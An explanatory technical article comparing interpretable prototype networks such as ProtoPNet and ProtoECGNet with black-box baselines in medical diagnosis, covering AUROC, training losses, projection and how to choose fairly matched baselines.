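# Comparing interpretable prototype networks with black-box baselines: does transparency cost diagnostic accuracy?

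## Prototype networks, black-box networks and the claim of equal accuracy

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring its similarity to learned examples, each representing a known class. In medicine, the input may be an X-ray, a brain scan or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and the classes are diagnoses. The examples come from real patients, so a doctor can look up the ones behind a diagnosis and judge whether the resemblance justifies it. An ordinary neural network provides no such examples, so researchers call it a black box.

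Prototype methods are new to medicine. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, counted 486 studies of them in medical imaging up to November 2026, the earliest from 2019 and more than four-fifths from 2024 or later. Some of these studies use prototypes to learn from a small number of labelled images rather than for explanation. Researchers who do aim for explanation often also claim that their networks lose little or no accuracy. If that is true, hospitals have little reason to choose a black box, but the claim is harder to check than it appears.

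### From recording to diagnosis

A standard ECG has twelve leads, each of which traces the heart's voltage from a different angle. Ten seconds of recording at 100 measurements a second gives a grid of 12 by 1,000 numbers. In a black-box network, the first group of layers, called the backbone, uses many small filters to turn this grid into a few hundred numbers called features. For each diagnosis, a final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the filters and weights until the scores fit the diagnoses that cardiologists gave to thousands of past recordings.

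Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but a feature may not correspond to anything a cardiologist has a word for. Learning that feature 212 added 0.3 to the score for a heart attack is not useful. One common remedy is to have another program compute a saliency map afterwards, highlighting the parts of the input that most affected the score. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, object that such a map shows where the network responded but not why it reached the diagnosis.

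A prototype network keeps the backbone and changes what comes after it. The model for most later designs is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built to identify birds in photographs. Its backbone turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with one list of features for each of the 49 regions. A prototype is a list of the same length, and the network holds ten of them for each of 200 species. For every prototype, the prototype layer computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 regions and converts it into a similarity score:

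similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A distance of zero gives the highest possible score, and a large distance gives a score close to zero. For each prototype, the layer keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly some part of the photograph resembles that prototype.

For each species, the last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers, and the network predicts the species with the highest total. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. A later step pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that each species' total depends mainly on which prototypes the bird resembles. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392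 against one of its wing. With weights of 1, those two matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's total.

One step remains, because a prototype fresh from training is still only a list of numbers that nobody can look at. Projection replaces each prototype with the features of its closest real training example of the same class. After that, every prototype has a picture to go with it. (Projection also alters the numbers on which the prediction depends, which is one of several ways a prototype layer can cost accuracy.)

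*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, explains that researchers regard ProtoPNet as interpretable in itself because its final layer is a simple linear sum, which is easy to analyse, and uses only prototypes that reflect real data. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the displayed image may not show everything that influenced the result. Le and colleagues point out that the features of one image region can depend on pixels well outside the box displayed. Of the 101 medical imaging papers they examined in detail, 26 offer explicit explanations by part or by case, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful to the computation.

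### The PTB-XL recordings

A bird belongs to only one species, but a single ECG may show an old heart attack, an irregular rhythm and a thickened heart wall. Multi-label diagnosis gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each condition. This requires a small change to the network's final layer, which converts each total into its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores do not have to add up to 1. *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging* (De Santi, Piparo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier prototype network for chest X-rays, XProtoNet, that works this way, with one weighted sum of similarities per disease.

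The usual public dataset for testing ECG models is PTB-XL, a German collection described in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020). It was released with 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients, dating from 1989 to 1996. Version 1.0.3 has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients because later releases dropped duplicates, according to *Homeostasis-Inspired, Quality-Adaptive Preprocessing for Multi-Label ECG Diagnosis*.

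PTB-XL uses 71 labels, made up of 44 diagnoses, 19 descriptions of the waveform's shape and 12 heart rhythms, with four labels counted as both diagnosis and shape. Only 705 of the original recordings have a single label, and 4,771 have four or more. Some labels are far more common than others. Normal sinus rhythm appears in 16,782 recordings, while second-degree atrioventricular block, a fault in the signal between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, appears in 14.

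Anyone who trains a network on such a collection has to hold some of it back, because a network can fit its training recordings closely and still do badly on new ones. Researchers usually divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, the validation set to make choices such as how many prototypes to use and when to stop training, and the test set only to calculate the final score.

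Wagner and colleagues divided the recordings into ten parts, or folds, so that research groups could compare their results. They kept all of a patient's recordings in the same fold. More than 2,000 patients have several recordings, and a network might otherwise score well on a test ECG because it had trained on another from the same patient. They filled the ninth and tenth folds only with recordings from patients whose ECGs a cardiologist had certainly checked, and recommended the ninth for validation and the tenth, which holds about 2,200 recordings, for testing.

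### ProtoECGNet

Sethi and colleagues used this same division to train and test ProtoECGNet, a prototype network that covers all 71 labels. Earlier prototype networks for ECGs had dealt mostly with rhythm alone, from one or two leads. ProtoECGNet has three branches, each with its own backbone and prototypes. Two physicians assigned each label to a branch according to how a doctor would look for it.

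The rhythm branch handles 16 labels, with prototypes that span the full ten-second recording. The morphology branch handles another 52, for conditions that show up in the shape of the waveform. Its prototypes cover windows of about 0.94 seconds, and the layer slides each one along the recording and averages its five best matches. A third branch handles the last three labels (a normal ECG, the effect of the drug digitalis, and electrolyte disturbance), using patterns that spread across all leads and the whole recording. The similarity score follows the same logic as ProtoPNet's, but depends on the angle between two lists of features instead of the distance between them. For each of the 71 labels, a final layer computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores from all three branches.

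The clinician gets a pair of ECGs. For one test recording, the network's output was anteroseptal myocardial infarction, a heart attack that affects the front of the heart and the wall between its lower chambers. The explanation shows that recording beside one from the training set, with the stretch from 5 to 5.9 seconds marked in the first and from 8.9 to 9.8 seconds in the second, and gives their similarity as 9.0872. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the match rests on raised ST segments, the part of the trace just after each main spike, in the leads over the front of the chest. The explanation does not specify what the two stretches have in common, so a person still has to work that out.

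### Measuring accuracy with AUROC

The share of correct answers is a poor measure when most conditions are rare. A program that always answered "no" to second-degree block would be right on more than 99.9% of PTB-XL records. Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of sick patients a test detects against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, at every cut-off.

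The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. It can be computed by pairing every patient who has the disease with every patient who does not. A pair counts as 1 if the patient with the disease has the higher score, ½ if the scores are tied and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average over all pairs.

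Six invented patients are enough to see it work.

| Patient | Heart attack? | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.6 |
| C | yes | 0.4 |
| D | no | 0.7 |
| E | no | 0.4 |
| F | no | 0.1 |

There are nine pairs. Patient A outscores D, E and F, for 3 points. Patient B loses to D but outscores E and F, for 2. Patient C loses to D, ties with E and outscores F, for 1½. The total is 6½ out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. If patient B had scored 0.75, B would have outscored D too, and the AUROC would have been 0.83. With only three positive cases, a small change in one patient's score can change the AUROC substantially.

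Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every sick patient ranks above every healthy one. The measure depends only on this ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every estimated probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though patients at extreme risk would then appear to be safe. They add that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful, because the measure doesn't account for how harmful a missed case or a false alarm is.

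Any AUROC also depends on which patients happen to be in the test set. Hanley and McNeil analysed one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. Across the 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, the AUROC was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. If researchers repeated the whole study many times on fresh samples of patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

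A popular way to get the interval today is the bootstrap. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. Some patients appear in the new set more than once and others not at all. The computer recalculates the AUROC, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Van Calster and colleagues did this with 894 women who had ovarian tumours, and found that a model for estimating the risk of cancer had an AUROC of 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93.

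### The result and the claim

Sethi and colleagues summarized the AUROCs for the 71 labels in two ways. The macro-AUROC is their plain average, and the weighted AUROC weights each label by its number of positive cases. The most accurate black-box baseline they trained was a standard 18-layer residual network. Its macro-AUROC of 0.925 equals that of the best single networks in the PTB-XL benchmark study, *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020).

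| Network | Macro-AUROC | Weighted AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best black-box baseline | 0.9250 | 0.9081 (0.9012 to 0.9147) |
| ProtoECGNet | 0.9132 | 0.9066 (0.9000 to 0.9128) |

The prototype network scores lower on both measures, by 0.0118 on the first and 0.0015 on the second. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that its macro-AUROC is slightly lower. They interpret the overlap between the two weighted intervals, which come from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, as "indicating statistically comparable performance". In their conclusion, they make the slightly stronger claim that prototype learning can handle a task of this complexity "without sacrificing performance".

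In 2018, Chen and colleagues used the word "comparable" for accuracy losses of up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the prototype layer lowered accuracy on birds from 81.5% to 78.0% with one backbone and raised it from 75.1% to 78.0% with another. A gap of about 0.01 or less looks modest by comparison.

Still, calling the networks "comparable" on the basis of four numbers involves several decisions. One is whether to compare against a black box that Sethi and colleagues trained themselves or the most accurate one available for the task. Another is which average should count, since the macro gap is nearly eight times the weighted one and only the weighted scores have intervals. Those intervals may come from resampling a single test fold, in which case it is unclear how much of the real uncertainty they capture. It is also unclear whether overlapping intervals show that two networks perform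 alike, when Sethi and colleagues tested both on the same recordings and had set no limit on the loss of performance they would accept.

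## How a prototype layer can lower or raise accuracy

A prototype layer restricts a network in four ways. It replaces the backbone's features with a fixed number of similarity scores, requires every prototype to match a real training example, ties each prototype to a class, and usually pushes many of the final layer's weights towards zero. Each restriction can lower accuracy by discarding information that a black-box network would use, but it can also raise accuracy by keeping the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

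### From features to similarities

ProtoECGNet compares a list of features z, taken from a patient's recording, with a prototype p of the same length:

S(z, p) = a × (z · p) / (‖z‖ × ‖p‖)

Here z · p means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, ‖z‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows, and a is a constant that sets the scale. The rest of the formula is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by the lengths already discards the overall size of the features, so if one recording's features are all twice as large as another's, both recordings get the same score.

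Having fewer prototypes than features loses more information. Suppose a backbone produces 512 features and the layer holds 168 prototypes, each covering the whole recording. The 168 scores depend only on the part of the features that lies along the prototypes' directions, so two patients whose scaled features differ only in a direction perpendicular to every prototype get identical scores, and no final layer can tell them apart. If at least 512 prototypes point in linearly independent directions, the scores lose only the features' overall length, and a final layer with unrestricted weights can compute any weighted sum of the scaled features that a black-box layer could.

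In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test so far of how much accuracy this step loses. They first trained a backbone and 1,000 prototypes on the Harvard-Emory ECG Database without diagnoses, training the network to give two ECGs from the same patient similar patterns of prototype scores. For each new task, they kept the backbone frozen, assigned 14 of the prototypes to each label, projected them onto real recordings and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to the similarity scores.

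The comparison network, PCLR, has the same backbone design, pretraining data and training objective, but it has no prototypes, and its logistic regression uses the features directly. The table gives macro-AUROCs for the full training sets, averaged over five runs. The number of similarities is 14 times the number of labels.

| Dataset | Labels | Similarities | Prototypes | PCLR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
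| ZZU pECG (children) | 4 | 56 | 0.776 | 0.810 | −0.034 |
| CODE-15% | 7 | 98 | 0.949 | 0.964 | −0.015 |
| EchoNext | 12 | 168 | 0.810 | 0.824 | −0.014 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 46 | 644 | 0.806 | 0.805 | +0.001 |
| CinC Georgia | 50 | 700 | 0.845 | 0.851 | −0.006 |
| PTB-XL | 71 | 994 | 0.881 | 0.878 | +0.003 |

The three largest losses are on the three datasets where the prototype network has fewer similarities than the backbone's 512 features. Where it has more similarities than features, it is within 0.006 of PCLR and slightly ahead on two datasets. The number of similarities can't be proven to be the reason from this comparison, because the six datasets also differ in patients and diagnoses, but Song and colleagues also varied that number on a single dataset. On EchoNext, whose labels are forms of structural heart disease, the macro-AUROC was 0.796 with 7 prototypes per label, 0.810 with 14,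 0.817 with 28 and 0.824 with 83. The last figure equals PCLR's but requires 996 similarities, and a doctor would find a score built from 996 comparisons harder to check than one built from 168.

With little training data, the loss in accuracy can be much larger. On CODE-15% with only 256 training recordings, the prototype network scored 0.790 and PCLR 0.887. On PTB-XL, however, the prototype network scored higher at every training size.

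The two backbones in this comparison have the same design but different weights, because one was pretrained with prototypes. A smaller experiment by Song and colleagues removes that difference by using the same frozen features throughout, taken from ECGFounder, a large black-box ECG network. They fitted one logistic regression to the features themselves and others to the features' similarities with 14 prototypes per label. On EchoNext, the features scored 0.802 and the prototypes scored 0.785 to 0.789, depending on how the prototypes were chosen. This loss of 0.013 to 0.017 is close to the 0.014 in the main comparison. Randomly initialized prototypes did no worse than those found by clustering.

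These figures apply to frozen backbones. When the backbone and prototypes train together, the backbone can move useful information into the directions that the prototypes cover. This may be why the number of prototypes hardly mattered when Song and colleagues trained prototype networks from scratch on EchoNext. The networks scored 0.805, 0.805 and 0.804 with 7, 14 and 28 prototypes per label.

### The training loss

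Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a black-box network, it mainly measures how far the scores are from the correct diagnoses. Sethi and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which penalizes a confident wrong answer heavily. They then add four terms that concern the prototypes:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × separation + λ₃ × diversity + λ₄ × contrastive

The λs are fixed numbers that set the strength of each term. In the formulas below, N is the number of training recordings and S(i, p) is the similarity between recording i and prototype p.

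| Term | Formula | Effect of making it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | −(1/N) Σᵢ max S(i, p), over prototypes of the labels that recording i has | Each recording comes to resemble at least one prototype of its own diagnoses |
| Separation | (1/N) Σᵢ max S(i, p), over prototypes of the labels that recording i lacks | Recordings move away from prototypes of other diagnoses |
| Diversity | ‖PPᵀ − I‖² | Prototypes become less alike |
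| Contrastive | −(1/√K) × (A − B) | Prototypes of diagnoses that occur together move closer, and the rest move apart |

The first two terms come from ProtoPNet, where Chen and colleagues used squared distances instead of similarities. In the diversity term, each row of P is a prototype scaled to length 1, so PPᵀ contains the cosine between every pair of prototypes. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term would be zero if all the prototypes were at right angles to each other.

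In the contrastive term, K is the number of prototypes, and A and B are weighted averages of the similarity between pairs of prototypes. The weights depend on how often the prototypes' diagnoses appear together. If 100 training recordings have at least one of two diagnoses and 30 have both, the pair has a weight of 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B. Different kinds of heart attack often share the abnormal dips called Q waves, so it makes sense for their prototypes to be similar. Without the contrastive term, the diversity term would make them less similar.

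All four terms compete with the cross-entropy, so training may favor weights that give better-organized prototypes over weights that classify the training recordings slightly better. Better-organized prototypes may still improve accuracy on new patients, and the contrastive term appears to have had that effect. Adding it raised ProtoECGNet's macro-AUROC on the test set from 0.8855 to 0.9132, a gain more than twice as large as the remaining gap to the best black-box baseline. Macro-AUROC also rose, by 0.016 to 0.052, in the other seven versions that Sethi and colleagues tried, which used single branches, subsets of the labels or a simpler way of combining the branches.

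Part of this gain, from 0.8855 to 0.9132, may come from better-chosen strengths for the old terms rather than from the new contrastive term. Sethi and colleagues searched through 1,000 combinations of the four λs for the networks with the contrastive term. For those without it, they borrowed the λs from an earlier prototype network for brain recordings.

### Projection onto real examples

Projection moves each prototype to its closest real example, and the clustering term shortens the move by drawing recordings and prototypes together. Any move still changes the similarity scores and can change the diagnosis.

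Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it cannot. Take an image that ProtoPNet classifies correctly before projection, and let m be the number of prototypes per class. The theorem requires that each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance to the nearest region of the image, and that the same region is still the nearest afterwards. The prototypes of the correct class must also have been fairly close to the image to begin with. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how strict these limits are. The total for the correct class can then fall by at most Δ, and the total for any other class can rise by at most Δ, where

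Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

If the two highest totals were at least 2Δ apart before projection, the prediction stays the same.

With ten prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, prototypes of the correct species may move by up to 22% of their distance to the image, and prototypes of other species by up to about 18%. Δ is then 8.1, so the correct species needs a lead of 16.2 points, or an average of 1.62 per prototype. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A lead of that size on every prototype would be enough. However, the required total is at least about 13.9 for any δ, so the theorem gives no guarantee when the leading species' scores are close.

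It also assumes that each species' total ignores the prototypes of other species, but ProtoPNet's training initially gives them a weight of −0.5. The proof is even harder to apply to ECGs because it relies on ProtoPNet's distance-based similarity, which ProtoECGNet doesn't use, and because it concerns the top class for one image. AUROC depends on how patients rank against each other, so a change too small to alter any patient's diagnosis can still lower it by putting a healthy patient above a sick one.

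Experiments are therefore needed to show whether projection lowers accuracy in practice. Song and colleagues tested three versions of their pretrained prototypes on EchoNext. Each version had about 1,000 prototypes, so that the number of similarities would not affect the comparison.

| Prototypes | 72,475 training recordings | 256 training recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Not projected | 0.823 | 0.731 |
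| Projected onto the closest recording, whatever its diagnosis | 0.826 | 0.741 |
| Assigned to a label and projected onto a recording that has it | 0.824 | 0.720 |

Projection by itself helped slightly. Requiring the example to have the right diagnosis lowered performance by 0.002 with the full training set and by 0.021 with 256 recordings. Song and colleagues suggest that with so little data, a rare label has too few examples to choose from. The full PTB-XL dataset has the same problem for its rarest conditions. ProtoECGNet has five prototypes for each rhythm label, and those for second-degree atrioventricular block have to come from fewer than 14 recordings.

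Projection lowered accuracy when prototypes were transferred from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues trained prototypes on 20 diagnoses in the Harvard-Emory database, transferred them to EchoNext and trained them further there. The final macro-AUROC was 0.782 when they projected the prototypes onto Harvard-Emory recordings before the transfer, and 0.807 when they did not.

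### Class ties and sparse weights

If a prototype belongs to one diagnosis, a doctor can read high similarity to it as evidence for that diagnosis, but only if the final layer uses the prototype in the same way. ProtoPNet and ProtoECGNet therefore add a penalty when fitting the final layer, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights that link each class to the prototypes of other classes. The penalty drives many of those weights to zero or close to it.

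For birds, this restriction makes sense, because a photograph that resembles one species is evidence against the others. An ECG, however, can have several labels at once. Song and colleagues point out that a prototype with a raised ST segment may be evidence for several kinds of heart attack, and that a lack of resemblance to a normal rhythm may support a diagnosis of a paced rhythm. A penalty on the links between classes discourages the use of such evidence, so they left it out of ProtoSSL and applied a milder one that shrinks all weights alike. On EchoNext, each label's own prototypes still received larger weights than other labels' prototypes at every training size. Those other prototypes kept some influence, so a doctor who looks only at the label's own prototypes may miss part of the reason for a score.

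Refitting the final layer after projection can also recover some accuracy, because the weights can adjust to the prototypes' new positions. Chen and colleagues report that this stage improved ProtoPNet's accuracy despite the penalty.

In a 2024 experiment, a prototype network made more errors under a combination of stricter rules. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues trained networks to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, and tested them on 498 eye scans. An ordinary ProtoPNet made one error, and a black-box network with the same type of backbone made three. Their stricter version, Proto-BagNet, sets all weights between classes to zero, penalizes widespread similarity and processes the scan only in patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It made 16 errors, while a black-box network limited to the same small patches made six. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.992.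 Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some choices that make the network easier to interpret work against its accuracy. Because several rules changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the zero weights contributed.

### Is a trade-off necessary?

Many researchers assume that more interpretability means less accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) examines this assumption without committing to a definition of interpretability, treating it only as a rule that allows some models and excludes others. The allowed models are a subset of all the models under consideration, so the best of them can't be better than the best model overall. Likewise, the best fit to the training set within the subset can at most equal the best fit without the restriction.

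This is the sound part of the claim that an interpretable model can at best tie. But a hospital would use the model that training produces, which is rarely the best one in the set. Dziugaite and colleagues split its error rate on new patients into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest error rate that any model in the set could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model using limited data. Restricting the set can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error, since a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted network has an approximation error of 8% and an estimation error of 4%, while a prototype network has 9% and 2%. The prototype network would then be wrong for 11% of new patients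 and the unrestricted one for 12%, even though the best possible unrestricted network would be wrong for only 8%.

The subset argument is also difficult to apply to actual comparisons, because a prototype network is not always a restricted version of the baseline beside it. ProtoPNet takes logarithms of distances and keeps the highest score for each prototype, which an ordinary final layer cannot do. Neither kind of network is a subset of the other here, so we can't use the argument to predict which should be more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' results on birds, adding prototypes raised accuracy with two of the six backbones and lowered it with the other four.

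In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's creators, argues that accurate interpretable models often exist. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. The set of models whose accuracy is close to the best is called the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand.

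*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this can be proved, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the reasoning. If every complex model has a simpler one within a small distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ, then a ball of radius δ around any complex model contains a simpler model. A Rashomon set with room for four such balls that don't overlap therefore has at least four simple models.

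The supporting evidence is good in some fields. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the experience of Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models. All his models that used 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on the test sample, and making them more complex did not improve them.

This argument assumes that some simple model always comes close to the accuracy of a complex one. That is plausible when the data are a few dozen meaningful facts about a borrower. It is much less obvious for an ECG, which consists of 12,000 voltages, that every good network has a prototype network close to it in accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for such cases: if many different types of algorithm perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. The bird classification results do not suggest a large set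 by this standard, since the accuracy of the six black-box baselines alone ranged from 74.6% to 82.3%. ProtoSSL's results on PTB-XL and EchoNext are more direct evidence, because they include prototype networks that match their black-box counterparts.

Even if a good interpretable model exists, training may not find it. Rudin concedes that such models can be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an extreme example from logic, where finding a short formula that explains the data is computationally intractable but a longer, less readable one can feasibly be found.

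ProtoECGNet shows a milder form of the same problem. The contrastive term affects how the network trains, but not what it can compute. The network could therefore reach a macro-AUROC of at least 0.9132, but training without the term reached only 0.8855. Similarly, Song and colleagues raised the macro-AUROC of a prototype network on PTB-XL from 0.900 to 0.911 by starting from pretrained prototypes and a pretrained backbone instead of random values. A gap between a prototype network and a black box can therefore come from how researchers trained the two networks as well as from the prototype layer.

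## Choosing a black-box baseline of matched capacity

The choice of black-box baseline depends on what researchers want to measure. To measure how much the prototype layer reduces accuracy, they need a matched baseline, which is a black-box network with the same backbone, data, pretraining and tuning effort. If they want to know how much accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing the prototype network, they need to compare it with the most accurate black box the hospital could use, whatever its design.

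The strongest available baseline is at least as accurate as the matched one, so the hospital's loss has two parts:

hospital's loss = cost of the prototype layer + advantage of the best black-box design over the matched one

Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) give figures for both parts in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*. They trained networks to recognize 516 insect species from photographs, using three standard image backbones with and without prototypes. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across species so that common ones don't dominate.

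| Backbone | Black box | Prototype network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.32% | 79.06% | +0.74 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.01% | 80.47% | −3.54 |
| VGG-16 | 70.05% | 72.36% | +2.31 |

Their main results use ResNet-50, where the prototype network beats its matched baseline by 0.74 percentage points. The strongest black box, DenseNet-161, beats the prototype network by 4.95 points. In the formula, this gap is the sum of −0.74 points from the prototype layer and 5.69 from the better design. A prototype network built on DenseNet-161 would trail the black box with the same backbone by 3.54 points.

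The strongest available baseline must use only information that the hospital will have when it needs the diagnosis, and must run on equipment that the hospital can afford. Bahng and colleagues' black box scored 98.64%, but it was trained on the insects' DNA, so it is not a suitable baseline for a network that has to work from a photograph.

### Capacity and parameter counts

A network's capacity is the range of rules it can learn. Researchers often estimate it by counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, but two networks can have very different counts and the same capacity. Suppose a final layer turns 512 features into 71 scores. It has 512 × 71 = 36,352 weights. Adding a layer in front that turns the 512 features into 512 weighted sums raises the total to 298,496. However, a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so the larger version can't compute anything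 the smaller one couldn't.

Parameter counts are even less informative for networks with prototypes. ProtoECGNet's morphology branch has 18 prototypes for each of its 52 labels, or 936 in all. Each prototype holds 512 features at three points in time, so together they contain about 1.44 million numbers. A black-box final layer for the same labels would need only 26,624 weights. But projection sets all 1.44 million numbers to the features of real recordings, and the layer passes on only 936 similarity scores. Adding 1.4 million weights to the black box to match the count would therefore give it a freedom that the prototype network doesn't have.

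The number of weights also doesn't reflect how much data the network processes. PTB-XL provides each recording at 100 and at 500 measurements a second. A network can apply the same filters to either version without changing its number of weights, but the 500-measurement version takes about five times as much computation and preserves finer detail. Both networks in a matched comparison should therefore receive the same version. Sethi and colleagues used 100 measurements a second throughout.

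The safest way to match capacity is to use the same backbone on the same input, up to the exact point where the prototype layer begins. That point is easy to get wrong. Sethi and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network that normally averages its features over the whole input before the final layer. They removed this averaging from ProtoECGNet's two 2D branches to keep track of time, so a prototype in those branches that covers a full recording has 512 features at 32 points in time, or 16,384 numbers. If their 2D black box kept the averaging, its final layer received only 512 numbers. The prototype layer would then have had more information to work with, even though both networks nominally used the same backbone.

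Comparison with even a well-matched baseline shows only how one kind of prototype layer affects accuracy on one task. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) compared three networks on an artificial task built from handwritten digits, in which the correct label depended on the separate channels of the image. The black box had an accuracy of 0.937. A prototype network that compared all channels at once reached 0.685 after the same number of passes through the data, while one with separate prototypes for each channel reached 0.978.

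### Pretraining, augmentation and ensembling

Pretraining, which means training a backbone on other data before the task itself, can matter as much as the design. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared five methods for pretraining ECG networks. For four of the methods, they used released networks already pretrained on the same collection of 800,035 recordings, and they retrained the fifth on that collection. The choice of pretraining data therefore could not explain any remaining differences between the methods.

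They also added a very weak baseline, an untrained backbone with random filters, and fitted only a final layer on top. On many tasks, it did as well as the best pretrained networks. This baseline would be useful for prototype networks too. If an untrained backbone comes close to both the prototype network and the black box, the task is probably too easy, or the test too noisy, to show how much the prototype layer reduces accuracy.

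Changing a backbone usually changes its pretraining as well. *GRAPE* (2026), which describes a prototype network for chest X-rays, replaced a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs with a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays. Macro-F1, which averages across classes a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.9001 to 0.8255. This drop does not establish that pretraining on X-rays hurts, because the new backbone kept the training settings chosen for the old one and the result comes from a single run. *GRAPE* therefore does not rank the two backbones.

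Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, is easier to match. In *Evaluating ResNet-Based Self-Explanatory Models for Breast Lesion Classification*, Bajcsi, Chira and Szenkovits (2025) rotated, skewed and flipped images of breast lesions until the training set was 33 times its original size. They then trained both the prototype network and the black box on this enlarged set.

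An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, whose errors partly cancel out. In the 2020 benchmark study for PTB-XL, an ensemble had a macro-AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.925 for the best single network. A prototype network with several backbones can benefit in a similar way, so its matched baseline needs the same number of backbones.

Ensembling can also overlap with tuning. *TabPack* (2026), a method for tabular data, trains 64 small networks with different settings and combines up to 32 of them, while most of its competitors are single networks with tuned settings. To measure how much its results vary, *TabPack* retrained only the networks chosen the first time, instead of repeating the whole process with new random seeds. This lowers its score but is closer to how the competitors were treated.

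### Tuning budgets and model selection

Before training a network, researchers choose settings such as the size of each training step, the number of prototypes and the λs in the loss. Tuning means training many versions with different settings and keeping the one that does best on the validation set. Suppose a program picks settings at random and 1% of combinations are excellent. The chance of finding at least one of these in n trials is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% for 20 trials and 87% for 200. A researcher who gives a new network 200 trials and the baseline 20 could find the new network more accurate even if the two designs were equally good.

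*PIDSMaker* (2026), a toolkit for testing systems that detect computer intrusions, recommends the same tuning protocol for every system, including baselines. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) searched two rounds of nine settings for each method on its image tasks, but cautions that grids of equal size don't imply equal tuning time.

Prototype networks need more tuning than most networks because they have more settings. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, suspected that some of the reported progress in these networks came from better tuning instead of better designs. They built a common framework, ProtoPNeXt, and searched for settings for each version of a prototype network, using 12 days of computing time on the bird photographs and six days on photographs of dogs. They chose the settings on a validation set. The table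 shows their results for the original ProtoPNet design with one change, cosine similarity in place of distance.

| Photographs and backbone | Black box | Original ProtoPNet | Tuned, with cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 74.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 85.4% |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | 77.3% | 73.6% | 78.8% |

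(The bird results for DenseNet and VGG are missing here because Willard and colleagues' own tables disagree about which figures belong to which backbone.)

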